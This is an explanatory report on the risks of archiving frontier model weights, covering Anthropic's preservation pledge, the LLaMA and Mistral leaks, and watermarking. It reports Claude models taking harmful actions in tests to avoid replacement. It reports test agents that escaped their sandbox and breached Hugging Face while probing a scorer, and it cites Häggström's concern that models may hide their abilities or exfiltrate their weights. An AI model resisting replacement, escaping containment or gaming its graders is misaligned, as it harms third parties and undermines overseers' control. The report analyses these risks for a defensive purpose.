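# Security risks of keeping additional copies of frontier model weights in research archives

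## Why researchers want old weights kept, and how another copy adds risk

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. In a large language model such as GPT-4 or Claude, they hold nearly everything the training produced, including the model's knowledge, its writing style and its tendency to refuse certain requests. They are stored as ordinary files. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, estimated in its report on protecting weights that the files for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) take up terabytes. Anyone with the files, the model's design and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

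OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through a website or an API. Researchers call these models closed, and call a model open-weight if anyone may download its weights. Companies can still move closed weights to outside sites. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating (2026) in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an article that van der Weij excerpted on the forum LessWrong.

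When a developer retires a closed model, everyone outside the company loses access to it. Researchers who hope to repeat their experiments therefore want an archive copy of the weights, kept for later study rather than for serving customers. Critics reply that each additional copy gives thieves another target.

### Experiments on retired models

Developers retire models mainly to free computing capacity. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explains that the cost of public access rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Storing the files is cheap by comparison. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. It names researchers' loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" as one of the downsides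 of retirement.

That loss already affects thousands of papers. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. They extracted every model each paper used and matched the closed ones to their developers' retirement dates as of June 2026. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its developer had since deprecated, and 34.3% on at least one that had already been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down. A paper counts even if the retired model was one baseline among many, so the figures measure exposure rather than ruined findings. The counts are also lower bounds, because only 14% of the model mentions gave an exact version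 and many of the vaguer ones matched no dated release.

Researchers can lose access to a model soon after studying it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) measured eight model variants, and a provider withdrew four of them a month later. Nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, when the company announced in March 2023 that it would withdraw the model (Blankvoort, 2026, *The benefits of open-source AI*).

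In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers cannot simply rerun an experiment on a model's successor, because the new version may behave differently. They cite a test of whether models could tell prime numbers from composite ones. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023 without renaming them, and scores on the test shifted by as much as 60%. Neither of the GPT-3.5 versions compared is still available, so nobody can investigate the difference between them.

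Safety researchers have a particular reason to want old weights kept, because some of their findings concern specific models. In 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) on computer code with security holes made it behave badly on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A follow-up, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), repeated the fine-tuning on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models, with secure code as a control. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

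OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. Its remaining self-serve customers will lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January. The company says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Without that capacity, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the GPT half of the experiment. Researchers will still be able to repeat the Qwen half, but without its original grader.

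Researchers need different things from an archive depending on their question. To test how a model behaves, they need someone to keep the exact version running and answering requests. Michaelov and colleagues point out that text output is not enough to study the mechanism inside a model. That work needs white-box access, which means being able to read the model's internal values, compute its gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights), or fine-tune it.

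Keeping old weights would solve only part of the reproducibility problem. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes an attempt to replicate studies that used OpenAI's services. It began with 69 articles and ended with a partial reproduction of two. Model retirement was one cause, but most of the problems were common to empirical software engineering in general. Commercial products also add hidden instructions, filters and other software that affect the model's answers. To support replication, an archive would therefore need the surrounding code and settings as well as the weights, which would also make it more useful to a thief.

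### What a thief gains

According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power for inference, which means running the model. A thief might infer the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, from the weights themselves, and a complete archive would include it anyway. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At that rate, the price of training GPT-4 would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures for 2024 models, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is what makes theft attractive.

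The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that serves a model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and add filters after an incident, but it cannot do any of this for a copy on someone else's machines. A stolen copy keeps the refusals it learned in training, but further training can weaken them. The fine-tuning experiments above damaged the behaviour of well-aligned models using only a set of flawed programs. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy, as Meta found when its LLaMA model leaked in 2023.

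The theft of a sufficiently capable model could have grave consequences. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, lists faster cyberattacks and novel pandemics among the possible results.

A defender has to protect every copy every year, because a thief needs to succeed only once. The archive copy is also the one most likely to be neglected, since it earns no money and nobody uses it from day to day. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack route, which includes backups, researchers' local copies and forgotten files left over from training. Its examples come from outside AI. A thief took a laptop onto which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had copied records of 17.5 million people, and attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure system. The strength of the main system's defences made no difference in either case.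 A theft of weights could harm anyone, while an archive benefits a fairly small number of researchers.

### The arithmetic of copies

How much does one more copy add? Suppose that copy number *i* has a chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of theft in a given year, and that the thefts are independent of one another. The chance that every copy survives the year is the product of the individual chances of survival, so the chance of at least one theft is

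P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the yearly chance that someone steals a frontier model's weights. RAND's scores are expert judgements, on a scale of 1 to 5, of whether a single operation could succeed.

| Copies | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Five at 1% each | 4.9% |
| Five at 1%, and a sixth at 0.1% | 5.0% |
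| Five at 1%, and a sixth at 1% | 5.9% |
| Five at 1%, and a sixth at 10% | 14.4% |

Adding a copy raises the total risk of theft by the new copy's own chance of being stolen, multiplied by the chance that none of the others are. When the total risk is small, the increase is roughly equal to the new copy's own risk. A well-guarded sixth copy therefore adds very little, while a poorly guarded one can add more risk than the other five combined.

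The risk of theft grows with time, as it does with the number of copies. A copy with a 1% chance of being stolen each year has an 18% chance of being stolen over 20 years, and one with a 0.1% annual chance has a 2% chance over the same period. This matters more for an archive, which has no natural closing date, than for a product that the developer withdraws after two years.

### Trust boundaries

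The formula's first error is to assume that the risk to each copy is independent. If ten files sit on one storage system under one set of administrators, an intruder who takes over the system can read all ten. If the chance of such an intrusion is 1% a year, the risk to the ten files together is about 1%, not the 9.6% that the formula gives. Risk should instead be counted by trust boundary, which is a set of people, machines and suppliers whose failure exposes every copy inside it. A developer that puts an archive copy on the system where it already keeps the original adds very little risk while the original stays there. Sending the same file to a university adds risk from the university's staff, network and contractors, and from the transfer.

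Two institutions can also fall to the same attack if they rent storage from the same cloud company or run the same flawed software. For given chances of theft at each, this overlap makes the chance that at least one copy is stolen lower than the formula gives, but one break-in may expose both copies.

Commercial service already spreads models across several boundaries. Anthropic lists versions of its models on platforms run by Amazon and Google, which have their own retirement schedules. The copy of OpenAI's o3 weights at Los Alamos is more like an archive. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August 2025 the model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network shared by researchers from several nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI will withdraw o3 from its own interface on 11 December 2026, so this copy may well outlast public access to the model.

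The security boundary should include people and suppliers as well as machines. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how, in April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release, through access the company had given to an outside contractor. The group was able to use the model but did not obtain its weights. The incident still shows how an extra party can open a way in that the developer's own staff would not have opened.

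A well-informed attacker also compares the copies and targets the least protected one, so a poorly guarded archive would attract attempts that a fixed percentage does not account for. An archive better protected than every live copy might attract none while the live copies exist, but it could become the only target left once the model is retired.

### Live and offline copies

A copy that serves customers is hard to isolate because it must be online at all hours, it runs on many servers, and engineers need access to those servers to maintain them. An archive copy can instead sit on disconnected drives in a locked room that only a handful of people may enter. At its highest level of protection, RAND recommends a similar arrangement for all weights outside production use, with a network that has no outside connection and rules that stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data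 out of the room. Weights are better suited to this kind of isolation than most secrets. A later RAND report contrasts them with algorithmic insights, which leak through conversations and documents, whereas a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers.

As an invented example, suppose a model spends two years in service inside five separate boundaries, each with a 1% yearly chance of theft. By retirement, the chance that someone has stolen it is 9.6%. If the developer then wipes the live copies and keeps one offline at 0.1% a year, 20 years of storage raise the lifetime total to 11.4%, most of which comes from before the archive existed. With an archive at 1% a year, the total would reach 26%, so the conclusion that an archive adds little risk depends on the offline copy being safer than the live ones.

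A copy kept offline may not be safe. RAND cites a count of 17 families of malware, found over fifteen years, that used USB devices to reach machines with no network connection. One expert told RAND that secret government networks that test their own isolation find about 300 unintended connections a year. Drives are also small enough to lose. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street, and it held details of the airport's security patrols. A yearly estimate of risk also may not hold for two decades, because attackers' tools are improving so fast. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it shrank from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026.

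The main difficulty for research is that nobody can experiment on a model while it is only in offline storage. Each time researchers use an archived model, someone has to load it onto working machines, so a live copy exists alongside the offline one during that period. The yearly risk of an archive therefore depends as much on how often people use it, and under what conditions, as on how they store it.

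### Harm as well as likelihood

The risk of theft depends on both how likely it is and how much harm it would do. That harm may shrink as a model ages, because defenders fix the software flaws it could have found and newer models, some of them open-weight, overtake it. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* see China's open-weight models narrowing the capability gap with the United States. Once attackers can do the same damage with a free download, a theft carries almost no marginal risk, meaning it adds almost nothing to the harm they can already do.

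Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of being stolen each year for 20 years. If the harm a theft would do stays constant, the expected harm is 18% of the harm from a theft on the first day. If the harm halves every two years, the expected harm drops to about 3%, most of it in the first few years. If the harm does fall this quickly, delaying the transfer of weights to an outside archive would remove much of the archive's danger, but researchers would have to wait for access.

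Old weights may not become less dangerous with time, however. Help with making a pathogen does not go out of date the way a software exploit does. Some archived versions could also be more dangerous than any the public used, such as the variants without safeguards that developers keep for testing. Archivists would have to estimate the decline in risk separately for each model.

### The risk of losing the only copy

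Keeping one archive copy, or none, seems safest against theft, but a single copy can be lost to fire, decay or a mistaken command, and no experiment can recover it. Cryptographers have faced the same conflict in storing secret keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) observes that keeping the key in one well-guarded place is the most secure arrangement but is "highly unreliable", because one accident can destroy it. Storing copies in several places makes loss less likely but increases the danger of a breach. *On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) states the tradeoff precisely. With *n* copies, the secret survives the destruction of *n* − 1 of them, but the theft of any one reveals it.

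They also describe the reverse arrangement, in which an owner splits a secret into *n* pieces so that all of them together restore it and any smaller number reveals nothing. This makes theft very hard and loss very easy. Shamir's scheme lies between the two extremes. It hides the secret in a polynomial, a curve that any *k* of its points determine completely, and gives one point to each of *n* custodians. Any *k* custodians can recover the secret, while *k* − 1 learn nothing about it.

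The table compares these arrangements, assuming that each location has a 1% chance of theft and a separate 1% chance of destruction each year, independent of the other locations.

| Arrangement | Secret stolen within a year | Secret lost within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 1% |
| Three full copies | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Three pieces, all needed | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Three pieces, any two enough | 0.03% | 0.03% |

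Both risks are more than thirty times smaller with the last arrangement than with a single copy. Durability and secrecy therefore conflict less than one would expect from the number of copies, provided the three locations really are separate trust boundaries. If one administrator controlled all three vaults, the figures would move back towards those in the first row.

For files of several terabytes, it is more practical to encrypt the weights, store the encrypted files in several places, and split only the key, which is tiny, among custodians. A thief who takes the files without the key cannot run the model. Custodians can lock away a signing key or a safe combination this way for years, but researchers want to use a model, and ordinary hardware cannot run encrypted weights. Each time they use it, enough custodians have to combine their pieces of the key, and the machine that receives the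 key then holds the whole model unencrypted.

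## Anthropic's pledge to keep the weights of retired models

The simplest way to archive a closed model is to leave its weights with the company that trained it, since that requires no transfer to an outside custodian. Anthropic publicly promised to do this in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, announced on 4 November 2025.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not define "significant". Read literally, the pledge includes Claude 1, which Anthropic withdrew in November 2024. It also includes models used only inside the company, some of which may be more capable than any on sale or have fewer safeguards.

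Anthropic gave four reasons for the pledge, each a downside of retiring models. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement, so Anthropic wants to make retirement less alarming to them. Some users prefer an older model to its successor. Researchers still have much to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with new ones. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The case for an archive does not depend on it. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, dismissed the talk of model welfare as science fiction but said he was "100% in favor of archiving model weights".

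Anthropic did not specify how it would protect the weights, where it would keep them, how many copies it would hold or whether outsiders could study them. A single encrypted drive in a vault and a dozen copies on an office network would both satisfy the pledge, though they carry very different risks of theft. Anthropic also promised to keep a report on each retired model, including a recorded interview with the model, but did not mention keeping the code and settings needed to replicate research.

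### Access after retirement

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying claude.ai users and, by application, on its API. The company intends to approve applications liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers found the model's character unusually interesting, and it made no commitment to treat later models the same way. When a model is retired, the public normally loses access and the company keeps the weights internally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

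Anthropic has since retired seven more models: Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5 in February 2026, Haiku 3 in April, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June, Opus 4.1 in August and Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. In its list of retirements, Anthropic repeats its promise to keep the weights and says it hopes to make past models public again "at some point", but it offers no continued access to any of the seven.

The retirement of Opus 4 creates a problem for safety research. When Anthropic announced its pledge, it cited Opus 4 as a model that resorted to harmful behaviour in fictional tests when it faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic retired the model seven months later, so outside researchers can no longer check that finding through the company's API. The weights still exist, but only people whom Anthropic allows can use them.

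Even the arrangement for Opus 3 gives researchers only text output, not white-box access. Cost keeps Anthropic from offering every old model this way. According to Mowshowitz, engineers have to keep an old model compatible with changing systems, and the company must either reserve machines for the model or load it for each request, which is slow and expensive. He still thinks Anthropic should offer continued access to its major models, at a higher price and with worse performance if necessary.

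*Model weight preservation*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, cites estimates from three chatbots that storing one copy of Sonnet 4.5's weights would cost less than $100 a year. Chatbots' estimates are weak evidence, and a figure that low almost certainly excludes guards or a vault. The gap between the cost of storage alone and the cost of doing more does explain why a company might readily promise to keep its weights but hesitate to promise access to them.

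### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI has made a looser promise about one model, GPT-4. On 1 May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a farewell telling the model that the company would "keep your weights on a special hard drive to give to some historians", according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. He gave no date, named no historians and set no conditions. Giving historians the drive would place a copy inside a new trust boundary, which Anthropic's promise does not require.

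OpenAI's general retirement policy gives customers at least six months' notice for most models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster withdrawal. It does not cover what happens to the weights afterwards. The company must keep some of them, because it offers certain customers dedicated capacity to run models after their shutdown. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a clear policy on retired weights. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

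### Keeping a copy longer and making a new one

By pledging to keep the weights of retired models, Anthropic gave up the freedom to delete them later. The pledge does not require another copy, because Anthropic already has the files. Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic was keeping them anyway and took the announcement to formalise an existing practice. If he is right, the pledge has so far neither added copies nor extended the time they are stored.

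If Anthropic would otherwise have deleted each model at retirement, every later year of storage results from the pledge. The risk in those years depends on where the company stores the weights. If it keeps them on the same systems as its current models, within the same trust boundary, the chance of a break-in stays the same. Intruders could take more files, but those who already had the newest model would gain little from one several generations older, unless the older version lacked safeguards.

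The pledge does not require new copies of the weights, but it could lead to them, because a company that plans to keep files for decades would be unwise not to keep a backup at a second site. That backup would be a new trust boundary.

Anthropic still serves Opus 3, so its weights remain on machines that answer outside requests and are as exposed as any live copy. For other retired models, retirement could lower the total risk of theft if companies wipe the copies on their serving machines. However, a model may stay in use on Amazon's or Google's platform after Anthropic has withdrawn it from its own. Anthropic's published dates show when service ends but not when anyone deletes the copies used to provide it.

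The promise lapses if the company fails, which may be when the weights are in most danger. A bankrupt company loses its security staff, and its creditors may see the weights as an asset to sell. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it fails and hold them until they are safe to release. He opposes publishing retired weights now, partly because they would reveal trade secrets.

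### Häggström's argument for deletion

For most retired models, then, the promise adds little risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to it because of the exceptions. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, an essay from late 2025, accepts that Anthropic's reasons add up to a considerable case for keeping weights. He rejects only the idea of keeping them so that models do not turn dangerous, since in his view nobody should deploy an AI that people have to placate. His argument against the promise runs as follows:

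1. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities. A capable model may hide what it can do, and since GPT-4 appeared in 2023 people have often discovered new abilities in models months after release.
2. A model already in public use could therefore turn out to be extremely dangerous, for example because it can design biological weapons, break into computer systems or improve itself.
3. The developer must then be able to shut the model down quickly.
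4. If the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights after the shutdown may be "unacceptably reckless", because outsiders could steal them, or the model itself or a related AI could exfiltrate them.
5. Anthropic should break its promise in that situation, and if the situation is plausible enough, Anthropic should never have made the promise.

An emergency shutdown in June 2026 offers a partial test. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had launched them three days earlier, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Officials did not detail their concern, but Anthropic understood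 that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

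The episode supports Häggström's point that an alarm can come after release. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But the episode also shows that a developer can shut a model down at short notice without destroying it. If Anthropic had wiped the weights on 12 June, it would have lost two new models over restrictions that the government lifted 18 days later. Häggström is concerned with a far worse and better-established danger, but early evidence of a danger is likely to be disputed, and a company can cut off access first and decide about deletion later. If the yearly chance of theft is 1%, the chance of theft during a month's delay is less than 0.1%.

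A model that has been shut down cannot copy its own weights, and any other AI needs some connection to the place where the company keeps them. Moving the weights offline therefore removes most of the danger of exfiltration by an AI, as long as nobody reconnects the drives. Human thieves are harder to keep out. For a model that could help someone kill millions of people, even a 2% chance of theft over 20 years is far too much risk to accept for the sake of research. Häggström is right that keeping the weights could be reckless, though only in extreme cases.

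Deletion has limits as well. It does nothing about copies stolen before the danger came to light, and the developer would have to find every backup and every copy on its partners' platforms. The developer would still have the code, data and expertise to train a similar model. Its newer models, or its competitors', might soon have the same dangerous ability, and after that the old weights would add little risk. Researchers would also have lost their best chance to find out how the tests missed that ability.

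The last step of the argument does not follow from the others. If Anthropic ought to delete a model in some extreme situation, it should write an exception for that situation into its promise. It can do so without abandoning the promise for all its other models.

### Exceptions and deletion dates

Anthropic's announcement of November 2025 contains no exceptions, but its Responsible Scaling Policy already included one. The policy ties the security a model requires to how dangerous its abilities are. In the version before a 2026 rewrite, Anthropic said that if it could not yet give a model the required protection, it would first try interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If these did not reduce the risk enough, it wrote, "we will delete model weights", though it expected to need this step rarely. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement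 which rule would prevail if the two conflicted.

Häggström's standard is stricter than the one in that policy. Anthropic would have deleted weights that it could not secure to the required level, while he would have it delete a sufficiently dangerous model even if its weights were well guarded. The two standards could lead to different decisions because the required security level did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic reasoned that a model at that level would add little to what such attackers could already do.

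*Model weight preservation* calls Häggström's concern "fairly compelling" from a safety perspective. It discusses the reply that an unbreakable promise might make it easier to strike deals with misaligned AI systems, but argues that such a promise is unlikely to be credible and that one with safety exceptions would probably be more credible. This seems right, because few people would expect a company to keep weights that it believed could cause a catastrophe, or a government to let it.

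If an exception to the pledge were vaguely worded, a company could delete any model that had become embarrassing and call it a safety measure. For researchers to rely on the pledge, the exception would have to name the dangers that justify deletion and give someone besides the company's executives a say in the decision. Anthropic's earlier policy went some way towards this by requiring executives who approved interim measures to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

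A reader who commented on Häggström's essay suggested a compromise. The developer would move a dangerous model's weights to an offline, maximum-security facility, where safety researchers could investigate why the model behaved as it did. On a fixed date, the developer would permanently delete the weights.

A deletion date helps less when the harm a theft could do declines quickly. If a vault has a constant, low chance of theft each year and a theft would do the same harm in any year, as it might with a model that can help make a pathogen, deleting the weights after five years instead of 20 removes about three quarters of the expected harm. If the harm halves every two years, as it might with a model that is good at hacking, the earlier date removes less than a fifth, because most of the expected harm falls in the first few years. Strong security in those years therefore matters more for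 hacking than the deletion date does.

Researchers would also use the facility most in the early years, so the weights would be most exposed when they were most dangerous. After deletion, nobody could check the researchers' findings on the original model, which is the problem archives are meant to solve. The developer could postpone the date if important work was unfinished, but repeated postponements would turn the compromise back into indefinite storage. If deletion were the default and researchers had to justify each extension, someone would at least have to weigh the risk again each time.

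## Leaked and breached copies: LLaMA, Mistral and Hugging Face

Anthropic's pledge leaves a retired model's weights with the company that trained it. An archive for outside researchers may have to send copies elsewhere, and two developers have already lost control of models that way. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week anyone could download it. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked through a customer. Intruders also broke into Hugging Face, which stores and distributes models for much of the AI field, in July 2026.

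### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (weights), on 24 February 2023. The models matched or beat much larger ones such as GPT-3 on tests, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta gave approved applicants the model files themselves, rather than access through an API, under a licence for non-commercial research. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta's promise to consider applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry "on a case-by-case basis".

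On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it on to others. At two bytes per weight, the four models total about 235 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The leak probably came from someone Meta had approved, not from a hacker. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier code, meant for tracing leaks, in the files. Days later, Meta had apparently taken no action against the leaker, and the torrent still worked.

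Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, and at least one GitHub repository went offline. But Meta could not reverse the leak, because a torrent has no central server to shut down and takedown requests do not remove files that people have already saved. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because any malicious actor could get it while most of the public still had little access.

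Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices after the leak, and in July 2023 Meta let anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. Far stronger models are now free to download, so the remaining copies of the leaked LLaMA add almost nothing to what an attacker can do.

Under Meta's arrangement, each approved researcher's computer became another place the weights could leak from. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files. With ten recipients, the chance of a leak is about 1%, but with a thousand it is about 63%. Careful vetting lowers the chance for each recipient but cannot protect the files after they are sent. An archive that sent weights to every qualified applicant would have the same weakness. It could keep the files in one place by letting researchers use the model on the archive's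 own machines.

Giving many people access to a model is a security risk even if none of them receive the weights. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that unauthorised use was "bound to happen". A developer can at least cut off intruders who never obtained the weights.

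### Mistral

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, so people soon suspected that it came from the company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. According to VentureBeat, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had authorised the customer to hold the copy, which in practice meant trusting everyone at the customer's company who could access the file.

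Mensch described the leaked model as an old one. Mistral had built it by retraining Llama 2, and had finished the main stage of training on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early tests the leaked model equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had made openly available. On one benchmark it came second only to GPT-4. A developer's staff may consider a model outdated because they are already working on its successor, even though outsiders still have nothing better. An archive should therefore judge whether a model is outdated by comparing it with what the public can already download.

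The leaked copy was also quantised, meaning someone had rounded its weights to make the model smaller and easier to run. Another user soon posted an unquantised version. Converting the weights back cannot restore the lost precision, but it can make a model easier to train further. Since the rounded copy performed so well, an archive would gain little security by giving researchers a quantised copy instead of the original, and their experiments would reflect the original model less accurately.

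Mistral apparently did not try to have the files removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the same page, one user asked for the model to be taken down, and others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. A takedown would probably have failed, as it had with LLaMA.

### Tracing a leak with a watermark

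Mensch also said the leaked copy was watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden mark that its owner could detect. He did not explain what the mark recorded or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. A watermark could help the company prove the model was its own, and perhaps identify the source of the leak, but it could not stop the employee from publishing the file or anyone else from running it.

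To identify a leaker, a developer has to put a different mark in each recipient's copy. *EmbTracker* (2026), a study of models that several parties train together, explains that a shared mark can prove the group's ownership but cannot show which member leaked the model.

Marking each copy of a model individually takes little computation. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit message in randomly chosen weights in one layer of a language model. The message recorded the time and origin of the copy, such as the data centre that held it. Adding it took a tenth of a second on a single chip. To test whether the mark would survive further training, they trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, a small amount. Fewer than 3% of the stored bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The researchers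 did not test whether the mark would survive a thief's deliberate attempt to remove it.

The owner needs the stolen file to read a mark of this kind. If a thief keeps the file private and sells access through an API, the owner needs a mark that shows up in the model's answers. The owner can create one by training the model to give unusual replies to secret questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, added 24,576 such pairs to a Llama model with little loss of performance. An owner could then give each recipient's copy its own set. The owner would need many pairs, because a question may become public once it has been used and several recipients might combine what they know of their copies to avoid detection.

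However, a determined thief can defeat most marks of this type. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten schemes, including the one just described, acting as a thief who holds the weights and runs the model as a service. They evaded every check under eight schemes, and 94% and 65% of the checks under the other two, while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers. Several attacks worked because the owner looks for a memorised reply, which the thief can disrupt by changing how the model begins its answers.

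Watermarks are therefore most useful against people like Mistral's over-enthusiastic customer, who may think twice if they expect the developer to identify them. They are much less useful against a spy who can remove the mark and doesn't fear a lawsuit. They also have a minor drawback for research, because marking a model changes its weights, so the marked copy is no longer exactly the model used in the original experiment. An archive could avoid this by keeping an unmarked original and marking only the copies it sends out.

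### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 700 agents took part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

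In this incident, agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, whereas the LLaMA and Mistral leaks each started with someone who had permission to hold the files. Hugging Face was storing customers' material at their request.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later, more detailed account, according to which the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents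 downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one group of connected machines.

None of the three organisations reports that the agents read or copied any private or restricted model weights, which is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that they did not. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face based its account on the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover and later corrected some details, including how long the attack had lasted. METR concentrated on agent behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The agents were also looking for something other than weights, and the published accounts do not show whether intruders who wanted private models could have taken them with the same access.

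Hugging Face undid some of the damage by revoking the stolen credentials and rebuilding the machines that the agents had taken over. If the agents had copied a model, it would have had no similar way to undo that.

Hugging Face had been breached before. In 2024 it disclosed unauthorised access to secrets (passwords and similar credentials) on Spaces, its service for hosting AI apps (Dataconomy, 2024). The platform is useful because it accepts files from the public and runs software on them, but this also gives attackers more ways to attack it. An archive of retired weights needs neither feature. If it rented space on such a platform, it would take on risks from services its researchers might never use.

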